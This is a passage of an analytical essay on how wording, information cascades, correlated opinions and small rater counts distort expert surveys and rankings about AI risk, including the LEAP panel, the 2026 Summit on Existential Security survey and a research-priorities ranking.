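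A second critic, whom Bouchard credits with convincing the institute, gave an example that shows how far a belief about AI can differ from a belief about the panel. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with 90% probability if rapid progress happens, and with 20% probability if it doesn't. Their probability that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" is then:

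0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

So the same person should answer 23% to a question about AI and 36% to a question about the panel's verdict. But the institute asked for neither. It asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid", and the average share that a person should expect is:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the person's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share if it doesn't. For someone with p at 23%, a at 80% and b at 30%, the expected share is about 42%. That person thinks the actual share will be either 80% or 30%, not 42%, and that 30% is more likely. Their best answer is 42% if the scoring rule penalises the square of the error, as the institute's did, but would be 30% if it penalised the plain size of the error.

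The expected share is certain to equal p, the probability of rapid progress, only if everyone on the panel would choose "rapid" when it was true and nobody would otherwise. Without that assumption, the published 23% is consistent with very different beliefs. If all the experts had assumed that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" when it was true and 20% would when it was not, the 23% would imply an average probability of rapid progress of 5%. If they had assumed 60% and 5%, it would imply 33%.

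Some panelists may not have made any such calculation. In the discussion below Bouchard's post, one of LEAP's forecasters said they had taken the question to mean the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The average may therefore combine answers to different questions, and no formula can separate them.

In the same discussion, one of the report's authors defended the question. The author argued that a direct forecast would be hard to score because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. The institute can instead count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions. The author also said that LEAP asks many questions, most of which have clearer outcomes.

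Some evidence for this approach comes from an experiment that Karger described to 80,000 Hours. In it, 1,500 members of the public, split into three equal groups, forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. One group had no financial incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without one. But the superforecasters' answers were estimates of how likely the events were, and a share of votes is not such an estimate. The experiment therefore supports asking people to predict what a well-chosen group would say, but not the institute's reading of the 23%.

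The author at first agreed only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" of the three. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI progress best matches the rapid scenario. The figure is the same, but with this wording most readers can no longer use it to answer the question they care about.

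For a later wave, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This produces a probability, but still one about the panel's verdict. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives two definitions of AGI. The main text requires a system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on most non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote requires it to outperform the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. Anyone quoting the forecast needs to know which definition the panelists saw.

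### When wording changes the order

A framing effect can leave a ranking unchanged if it affects every item alike. In the odds experiment, changing the format lowered both medians enormously, but the median for extinction from any cause stayed above the median for extinction from AI, at 2.5 times as high in one format and twice as high in the other. Similarly, a list of milestones keeps its order if asking about fixed periods delays every forecast by about the same proportion.

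A ranking becomes unreliable if its items come from questions in different formats. A milestone estimated to be 17 years away by one method and another estimated to be 34 years away by the other might be equally distant. Comparisons with measured risks are also unreliable. The public's 2% estimate for extinction caused by AI is 6,000 times the lifetime risk of dying from lightning in the institute's list, but the 1 in 30 million estimate is a hundredth of that risk.

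Respondents to priority questions must also decide for themselves what "important" means. The AI authors read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. Alignment would therefore rank higher by importance than by the value of working on it now.

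The survey's list of worrying scenarios has the same ambiguity as the OECD's importance scores, which combined probability and impact. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't distinguish concern about a scenario's probability from concern about its impact. The 272-expert study partly addresses this problem by specifying levels of severity.

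With invented figures for three risks, the choice of meaning is enough to change which one comes first:

| Risk | Chance in ten years | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Expected loss averted by an extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | 95% | $50 billion | $47.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Attack on the power grid | 20% | $400 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | $20 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion |

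Fraud ranks first by likelihood, the pandemic by expected loss, and the power grid by the value of extra spending. If respondents rank by different measures, the published order depends partly on how many of them used each one. Respondents could agree on every figure in the table and still appear to disagree about priorities.

Changing the time horizon can also reverse a ranking. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.001% for human extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030, ten times their figure for AI. For extinction by 2100, they gave 0.38% for AI, about five times their figure for nuclear weapons. If a question about which risk matters more doesn't include a date, respondents have to choose their own date.

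Rankings of policies and research areas also depend on how much money respondents imagine spending. Suppose a shared database of AI incidents costs $5 million and would benefit little from extra money, while a programme to secure computer chips achieves nothing until it has $500 million. Someone imagining a budget of $10 million should rank the database first, while someone imagining $1 billion might rank the chip programme first. Answers also depend on current spending. The 70% of AI authors who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more might answer "about the same" after spending increased, without having changed their minds.

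### What the list leaves out, and how finely it divides the rest

Respondents given a list can rate only the items on it, but a survey can instead ask them to name their own. In the surveys behind the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The organisation counted them as aware of the risk from AI if they mentioned AI, robots or computers, but not if they wrote "technology". This format avoids suggesting the risk to participants, but it counts someone who knows about the risk and would have listed it fourth as unaware. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) notes that whether free recall or a supplied list is better depends on the research question. For a ranking, free recall shows what comes to mind, while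 a list shows how people judge items they might not have thought of.

A supplied list can also suggest what is normal. Bouchard complained that LEAP offered nothing slower than its "slow" scenario, which included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The report's author replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. The author also said some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. Asking for the best match gives everyone an answer, but it groups people who expected no progress with people who expected a good deal. The options may also have made substantial progress seem like the minimum. Measuring that effect would have required giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

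An item's rank can depend on how finely the list divides its subject. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents worry most about losing control of AI and 40 about cyberattacks. If each picks one item, loss of control wins by 60 to 40. If the surveyors replace "loss of control" with "deceptive AI", "power-seeking AI" and "failures of oversight", and the 60 votes divide equally, cyberattacks win by 40 to 20. Rating every item separately avoids this split, but the three related items could then all score highly and take three places in a top ten, which would make the subject look more dominant than a single entry would.

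Splitting also matters for probabilities. The AI authors divided 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave the extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", an average of 9%. When they gave a separate probability for extinction or similar disempowerment, the average was 16.2% in the general version of the question. The first question covered at least as wide a range of disasters and was conditional on human-level AI existing, so one would expect its average to be higher. People may have given lower figures because they had to leave room for the other outcomes. Both medians were 5%, so the difference in averages comes mainly from people who gave high estimates.

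Some changes of wording make no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a definition of AI safety research that included an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. In a sample of 1,329, answers about how much to prioritise the field were almost the same with and without the extra example.

Few practitioner surveys are large enough to test the effect of wording by showing different versions to different respondents. If 53 people rate an item on a five-point scale and half of them see a different wording, the two averages could easily differ by half a point by chance (assuming a typical spread of about one point). A wording effect would have to be larger than that to stand out, and many items in a ranking are much closer together. Before the survey opens, a small team can still ask a few people what they think each question means. Grace and colleagues tested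 their new questions this way in interviews with AI researchers and students.

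## Are respondents giving independent opinions?

The average of many guesses is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses, because some are too high, others are too low, and the mistakes tend to cancel out. But they cancel only if people make different mistakes. If 43 of 59 respondents favour a priority because they all read the same essay, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the essay.

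People can agree without reaching their answers independently, and for different reasons. In an information cascade, people follow the earlier choices they can see and stop adding their own information. A researcher might take up a topic because respected colleagues have, even though her own evidence favors a different one, since she sincerely thinks they know more than she does.

Conformity is agreement for social reasons, such as wanting approval, and a person who conforms may privately disagree. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people gave an obviously false answer after seeing that everyone else disagreed with them. In a later version, anonymous participants also moved towards the group, but significantly less.

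Respondents may also have read the same sources. Even if each respondent judged those sources honestly and copied nobody, they will probably share any errors the sources contain.

Cascades, conformity and shared reading all look like agreement in a survey. Anonymity, the usual safeguard, works mainly against conformity, because someone who sincerely follows the crowd or trusts a flawed report gives the same answer in private.

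### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a cascade can form even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

Suppose people decide one after another whether audits or incident reporting would prevent more harm. At the outset, the two are equally likely to be the better measure. Each person has one piece of private evidence, which points to the better measure 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

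1. Maria goes first and follows her own evidence. Say it favours audits, so she chooses audits.
2. Tom can infer Maria's evidence from her choice. If his own evidence also favours audits, he chooses audits. If it favours incident reporting, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Priya sees both choices. If Maria and Tom disagreed, their choices cancel out and she follows her own evidence, just as Maria did. If both chose audits, she should choose audits whatever her own evidence favours.
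4. Everyone after Priya knows that she would have chosen audits either way, so her choice tells them nothing. They face the same decision she did and also choose audits.

Suppose Priya, who chooses third, has evidence that favours incident reporting. Maria's choice of audits cancels it out. Tom also chose audits, and although his choice is weaker evidence than Maria's because he may have tossed a coin, it is enough to make audits the more likely answer. If Priya calculates correctly, she gives audits a 57% chance of being the better measure. The hundredth person will reason in the same way, so a hundred people can agree even though their choices reflect the evidence of only two.

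Maria and Tom don't start a cascade only if their evidence conflicts and Tom's coin lands against Maria's choice. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, so there is a 79% chance that a cascade has begun after two people. If it hasn't, the next two people face the same odds. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 0.04%.

Maria and Tom start a cascade on the worse measure if Maria's evidence is wrong (30%) and Tom's is either wrong too (30%) or right but he loses the coin toss (35%). The probability of this is 0.30 × 0.65, or 19.5%. A cascade starts in 79% of cases, so about 25% of all sequences (19.5 / 79) end in a cascade on the worse measure.

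One person deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a queue of any length does only slightly better. A majority of three people who decided separately would be wrong 22% of the time, and a majority of 59 would be wrong about once in 1,600 cases.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence that B is better, but the one person whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so she falls back on general opinion and goes to A. Everyone else does the same. If the second person had ignored the first and gone to B, the third would have followed her own evidence to B, and so would everyone after her. Banerjee shows that a large enough group could be better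 off if its first few members had to choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

People who fill in a private questionnaire don't see each other's answers, but they formed many of their opinions beforehand, while watching which topics their colleagues took up and which projects won funding. Banerjee mentions academics who choose to work on a "hot" topic as a possible case of herding.

AI safety researchers also publish their arguments and data, which makes a lasting cascade less likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see earlier people's evidence as well as their choices. In that second model, each person adds evidence to a common pool even when they follow the crowd, so a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what people do. The risk of a cascade is greatest on questions where respondents know what leading figures favour but haven't examined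 why.

Cascades also rest on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse everyone's choice. By contrast, Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that conformity enforced by disapproval becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. So if most respondents abandon a priority after one modest new result, they more likely held it because of a cascade or a single shared source than because of social pressure.

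### How many opinions are 59 answers worth?

The effective sample size of a group with correlated opinions is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Over many such questions, each person errs too high about as often as too low, and the average squared error is σ². The average correlation between two people's errors is r. When r = 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's, and when r = 1, everyone makes the same error.

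The expected squared error of the group's average combines each person's own error with the overlap between every pair:

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent people, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the opinions of 59 respondents have an average pairwise correlation (r) of 0.3, their average is about as informative as the average of 59/(1 + 58 × 0.3) = 59/18.4, or about 3, independent opinions. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since no AI safety survey has measured r.

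The table compares 59 respondents, as in the summit survey, with 2,778, as in the AI authors survey, for several assumed values of r.

| Average correlation between errors (r) | 59 respondents are worth | 2,778 respondents are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,778 | none |
| 0.01 | 37 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

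Adding respondents soon stops helping, because averaging removes only the part of each person's error that others don't share. If r, the correlation between respondents' errors, is 0.3, one can think of 30% of the squared error as coming from something everyone shares, such as a misleading report, and that part remains however many people answer. Clemen and Winkler (1985) concluded generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For example, 59 people with r at 0.01 are equivalent to nearly four times as many independent respondents as 2,778 people with r at 0.1. A survey team can therefore gain more by recruiting people who read different sources and work with different colleagues than by sending out more invitations.

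We can't work out r from the spread of answers to a question, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Respondents can disagree strongly and still all give answers that are much too high.

Effective sample size matters only when a policymaker treats the answers as evidence about the world. If the aim is to count how many people hold a belief, 59 people who share it still count as 59. The errors that matter most for a ranking are those that favour one item over another, such as those caused by a widely read essay promoting a single risk.

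### Does seeing other people's answers make a group less accurate?

If correlated errors are harmful, one might expect groups to do worse after their members compare answers. Experiments on this have had mixed results.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Swiss police had recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone at a computer, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. For some questions they saw the group's average after each round, for others they saw everyone's individual estimates, and for the rest they saw neither.

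Students who saw other people's estimates moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's estimates. A range starting from the middle estimates typically had to include one more estimate at each end to contain it. The students nevertheless became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues warn that advice from such a group can mislead a decision-maker, because the answers are close together and look independent.

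A group can converge without its average becoming more accurate. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160, for an average of 110. After talking, they all settle on 110. The average is still off by 10, but because the answers now agree, an outsider might think the group had found the right figure. Individual answers did improve on average, with the mean squared error falling from 1,500 to 100. According to Becker, a later reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual students had improved in this way too.

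Becker and Devon Brackbill ran a larger experiment, first published in 2017, with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Those in the experimental groups belonged to networks of 40. They saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to before revising their answers twice. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections, while one randomly chosen person in each centralised network had far more than the rest.

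In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%, and the average error of individual members fell by 23%. In a control group, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and the group average did not improve significantly. The centralised networks followed their central member, improving when that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth and getting worse when it pulled the other way.

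Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement, and Lorenz and colleagues themselves report a slight fall in group error. So the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

In the decentralised networks, people with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. A mathematical analysis, *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022), similarly finds that, roughly, influence helps a crowd if its more accurate members are better connected and harder to sway.

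In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) tested this idea on data from six earlier experiments. Opinions converged in 90% of 2,236 trials. Whether the group average became more accurate depended on how much influence accurate people had compared with people whose views were already close to the average. Individuals usually became more accurate even when the group average did not.

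Whether unequal influence helps a group also depends on the pattern of its members' first guesses. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people made wildly high guesses, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because wild guesses distort a plain average and an influential person is unlikely to be among the few who made them. When the guesses formed a more even, bell-shaped pattern, equal influence worked better.

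It is hard to know whether AI safety meets the conditions under which discussion helps. Someone who often checks the calories in food can reasonably trust their own estimates, and others can reasonably follow them. Few people have had comparable feedback on their judgments about catastrophic AI risk. A researcher may be prominent because they have been right, or because they write well or started early. If a few prominent researchers shape what most respondents read, the field resembles a centralised network, and the average answer depends heavily on whether those researchers are right.

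### The summit survey

The February 2026 survey of the Summit on Existential Security has drawn this kind of objection. Before the event, the organisers surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and existential risk. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents distinguished sharply between the two outcomes. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

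The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual work. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for desk jobs alone.

Attendees also rated whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into several problems, from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps create a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest mean, at 0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well, averaged 0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, averaged −0.14. On this problem, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards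 more resources, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

In a separate question, 58 people picked up to three fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China–US relations were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents. Its low rank may only mean that attendees thought it already had more money than the other fields.

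A critic in the online discussion of the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them a reading list that included memos by prominent members of the same circle arguing for more work on human takeover, and then polled them. The critic said this let the organisers report, as their headline finding, that leaders in the field agreed. The critic associated the circle with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and with two shared offices, Constellation and Trajan House. The critic estimated that the circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

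An organiser accepted that the invitations were selective, which was to be expected at an event about existential risk. The organiser also confirmed that some talks and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people answered after reading them. But the organisers chose which memos to highlight only at the start, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes instead. Memos arguing for more attention to risks from aligned AI, such as concentration of power, received many votes, while some that the organisers had highlighted received fewer.

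The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data on this. Many had probably considered the questions long before, since disagreements about resources partly prompted the survey. The organiser's main impression was that attendees held a wide range of views.

The votes are good evidence that the organisers didn't impose the priority, but weaker evidence that attendees reached it independently. A ranking by votes shows each new reader what earlier readers liked. Lorenz and colleagues describe an experiment in which publishing download counts could turn almost any song of average quality into a hit. A popular memo can gain readers and votes in the same way.

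Some respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and others at 95%. This wide range makes strong social pressure less likely, at least on that question, but it doesn't rule out a shared error. The organiser's point about timing would be a much better defence if the data supported it.

Even a poll taken before any memo circulated would not have produced 59 independent forecasts. A single unexpected breakthrough or a war that cut off chip supplies would make nearly all the forecasts wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters had never read the same article. Half of the respondents gave an AGI date between 2031 and 2036. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped and errors are independent, their average of 2034 should be within about a year of the true date, but hardly anyone would claim such precision. If the correlation between errors (r) is 0.3, the margin grows to about five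 years.

Another commenter named five groups that the critic's description left out, including supporters of an AI pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at the AI company Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. If people within each group mostly share sources and assumptions, the number of independent opinions in the survey may be closer to the number of groups than to the number of respondents.

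The critic also thought attendees had read the resource question in two ways. It asked about resources "on the current margin", meaning small changes from present spending. Some attendees may have imagined a larger total budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another. A respondent's comment suggests a third reading, in which all the problems deserved much more support and the respondent's answers showed which seemed most neglected.

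Voting for more of everything doesn't change the order, but it can change whether an average is above or below zero. The average of −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover, which the organisers called perhaps their most surprising result, could come from attendees who wanted less spending on it, attendees who thought other problems were more neglected, or both.

### Detecting shared sources

The organisers could test the critic's explanation by comparing when each attendee responded with when they opened the memos. Suppose 35 people answered before reading any memo and 24 afterwards. The published total of 43 out of 59 who wanted more effort on human takeover could combine 25 of the 35 (71%) with 18 of the 24 (75%), in which case the memos probably made little difference. But if the split was 19 of the 35 (54%) and all of the 24 (100%), which gives the same total, the memos may have mattered a great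 deal.

Early and late respondents may differ in other ways. Busy people, for example, may both answer late and read less. A fairer test would be to survey a random half of the attendees before the memos and the other half afterwards. Surveying everyone twice would show who changed their mind, but not whether they did so because of the memos, the talks or conversations at the event.

A test at the event would still miss the influence of anything attendees had all read before they arrived. Surveyors can look for this by asking each respondent to name the two or three sources that most influenced an answer. If 40 of 59 people name the same essay, a policymaker can read it and judge its argument directly. People forget where their ideas came from, and two different articles may rely on the same data, but the question would be easy to add to most surveys.

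Surveyors can also ask respondents for both their own best estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) develops this into a method called pivoting. Together, the two answers help separate what the whole group knows from what individuals know.

Suppose ten people who have read the same report, with an estimate of 40, each estimate how many serious AI incidents a database will record next year. Each also has private evidence as good as the report, and these private figures average 60. Each person weights the report and their own evidence equally, so their estimates average 50. But the group has eleven pieces of evidence, the report and ten private ones, and weighting them equally would give about 58. The plain average is too low because it counts the report ten times.

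Each person expects the others' private evidence to resemble their own best estimate. So on average they predict that the others will say 45, halfway between the report's 40 and their own 50. These predictions are lower than the estimates themselves, which is a sign that the shared report is pulling the average down. A simple correction adds the difference of 5 to the average estimate, giving 55, which is much closer to 58.

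Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* found in three experiments, two of them on real-world forecasts, that a simple version of pivoting could significantly outperform the crowd's average. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction and notes that shared information can bias the average of even a large, skilled crowd. Pivoting suits dates and quantities better than ratings of importance, which have no true value to move towards. It may also fail in a small community where people already know their colleagues' views. They would predict the average correctly from memory, so there would be no gap between the predicted and actual averages to reveal the shared information.

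Measuring r requires questions whose answers become known. If the same respondents forecast 50 events that later resolve, an analyst can calculate each person's error on each question and see how often pairs of people erred in the same direction and by how much. The result might not carry over to questions about the distant future, where respondents have less evidence of their own and probably rely more on the same few arguments. It would still let analysts start from a measured r when they estimate the effective sample size, which they currently can't do.

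## How firm is the order in a published ranking?

A published ranking gives every item an exact place, even when neighbouring scores are almost equal or based on only a few answers. According to *Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021), published rankings typically include no measure of uncertainty. The research-priorities survey is useful for examining this problem because O'Brien and colleagues published how many people's answers went into each score.

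The survey went to 515 researchers between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 replied, a response rate low enough to bias the results by itself. It listed 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well enough. This produced 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area.

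For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

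O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, which can be at most 25. These areas came top:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns (forecasting which abilities appear as models grow) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
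| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The ranking covers only 76 areas because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either scale. They had invited 45 extra specialists to fill gaps, but still had to drop every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. The dropped areas include auditing mechanisms and ways to stop AI from concentrating power. A policymaker who doesn't see them in the list might assume that experts gave them low scores, but hardly any experts scored them.

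### Three ratings behind first place

Forecasting new abilities ranks first because all three people who rated its importance answered 5. If one of them had answered 4, its average importance would have been 4.67 and its promise score 19.83, putting it third. If that person had answered 3, its score would have been 18.42, putting it sixth. If that person had skipped the question, the area would have had only two importance ratings and would not appear in the ranking.

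Three identical answers are also weak evidence of agreement. If half of all specialists would strongly agree that an area is important, three chosen at random would all do so one time in eight. We should expect a few results like that in a list of 76 areas.

Averages based on few people tend to be extreme, so areas with few raters often end up near the top or bottom of a list. Eight of the ranked areas had only three importance ratings, and they came 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Chance may not fully explain this. Four of the five near the bottom belong to one category, the general theory of deep learning, which respondents may have thought unimportant for preventing severe harm.

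An area's rank is less sensitive to a single answer when more people rate it. Sixteen people rated detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities in AI models, which came sixth. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, the area would have dropped only to seventh.

One can estimate a margin of error for areas whose spread of answers O'Brien and colleagues published. Let I and T be an area's average importance and tractability. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, then approximately:

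variance of the promise score = T² × (variance of importance ratings ÷ raters) + I² × (variance of tractability ratings ÷ raters)

Monitoring of AI agents, in fourth place, had nine raters on each scale and variances of 0.50 and 0.44. Its standard error (the square root of the result) is about 1.4, which gives a 95% range of roughly 16.9 to 22.5. The published scores of the top 16 areas all fall within that range, although this was one of the five areas on which respondents agreed most. They disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be verified. That area came 45th, but its range runs from about 8.2 to 17.9, so it could plausibly have scored as high as the area in 11th place or as low as the one in 71st.

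The same formula would give an uncertainty of zero for the top area's importance, because its three ratings were identical. A formula based on the spread of answers is unreliable with so few raters.

First place in a ranking can be insecure even when the ranking uses a lot of data. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. The top two models were so close that two unexpected losses to weaker models had decided their order. The 272-expert Delphi also contains near-ties.

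The survey's list of the 15 "most promising" areas also does not match its stated rule. O'Brien and colleagues write that every area on it averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two fall short on tractability. Safety in interactions between AI agents, in 11th place, averaged 3.86, and the study of how language models reason, in 12th, averaged 3.50. The list contains the 15 areas with the highest promise scores. Applying the stated rule would also have produced 15 areas, but with those in 16th and 19th place instead of these two.

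### What multiplying the ratings assumes

Averaging agreement ratings assumes that the steps between answers are equal, so that moving from "neutral" to "agree" counts as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Suppose four people rate one area 5, 5, 3 and 3 and another 5, 4, 4 and 4, where 5 means "strongly agree". The second area has the higher average rating, 4.25 compared with 4. But suppose people answer "strongly agree" only when they expect an enormous benefit, so that ratings of 1 to 5 stand for benefits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Then the first area has the higher average benefit, 6 compared with 4.75.

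Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordered answers as ordinary numbers can reverse the true order of two groups. They recommend models that estimate the distances between answers instead of assuming them. Other researchers defend averages as reliable enough for most purposes. The small number of raters in this survey is probably a bigger problem than the use of averages.

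Multiplication also requires a meaningful zero, which an agreement scale lacks. The GovAI survey coded similar answers from −2 to 2. With that coding, the research area in last place, which studies how training algorithms find good solutions, would have averages of −1 and −0.67. Their product is positive (0.67), so the area would rank above "debate", a method of supervising AI that came 32nd in the published list. The order can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, although nobody would choose this coding for scores they planned to multiply. The top ten areas keep the same order under both codings.

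The product also doesn't measure expected benefit. A respondent who strongly agrees that research would "significantly reduce" a risk hasn't said how large the reduction would be. Research that might prevent an accident killing 200 people and research that might prevent human extinction could both get a 5 for importance, because both harms exceed the threshold of 100 deaths.

Car manufacturers have had similar trouble with multiplied ratings. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) explains that engineers traditionally rated each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. A life-threatening fault that inspectors would easily detect (10 × 6 × 2) scored 120, the same as a barely noticeable fault that they would probably miss (2 × 6 × 10). In 2019, American and German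 industry groups published a handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity and sorts faults into high, medium and low priority. The table gives the life-threatening fault high priority and the barely noticeable one low priority.

The promise score hides similar differences. Controlling who can access an AI model's internal parameters ranks joint third for importance, at 4.75, but 44th for promise, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A small foundation might reasonably pass over it, but a government that can spend far more should start from its importance and ask what a larger programme would achieve. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and suggest they need longer and larger programmes. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* also notes that many of the most important measures in its exercise were among the hardest to carry out.

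### When different people rate different areas

People use rating scales differently, which can distort a ranking when they rate different things. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes a lenient reviewer who always gives scores between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. If each reviews one paper, the lenient reviewer's paper always scores higher, however bad it is. Averaging over many reviewers reduces the problem, but when an item has only three or four raters, they may all happen to be lenient.

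Wang and Shah also prove that such scores contain some information. Suppose one assigns two papers to two reviewers at random, then picks the paper with the higher score with a probability that rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap between the scores grows. This method picks the better paper more often than a coin toss would, however differently the reviewers use the scale. But the proof depends on random assignment, so it doesn't apply to the research-priorities survey, where respondents chose their own categories.

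Comparisons within a category are safer than comparisons between categories, because mostly the same people rated the areas in a category. The few respondents who gave forecasting new abilities a 5 for importance probably also rated another area in its category, the theoretical limits of transformers (the design behind most language models), which averaged only 2.33. We can be more confident that these respondents ranked forecasting above transformer limits than that specialists in general rank it above evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, which a different group may have rated.

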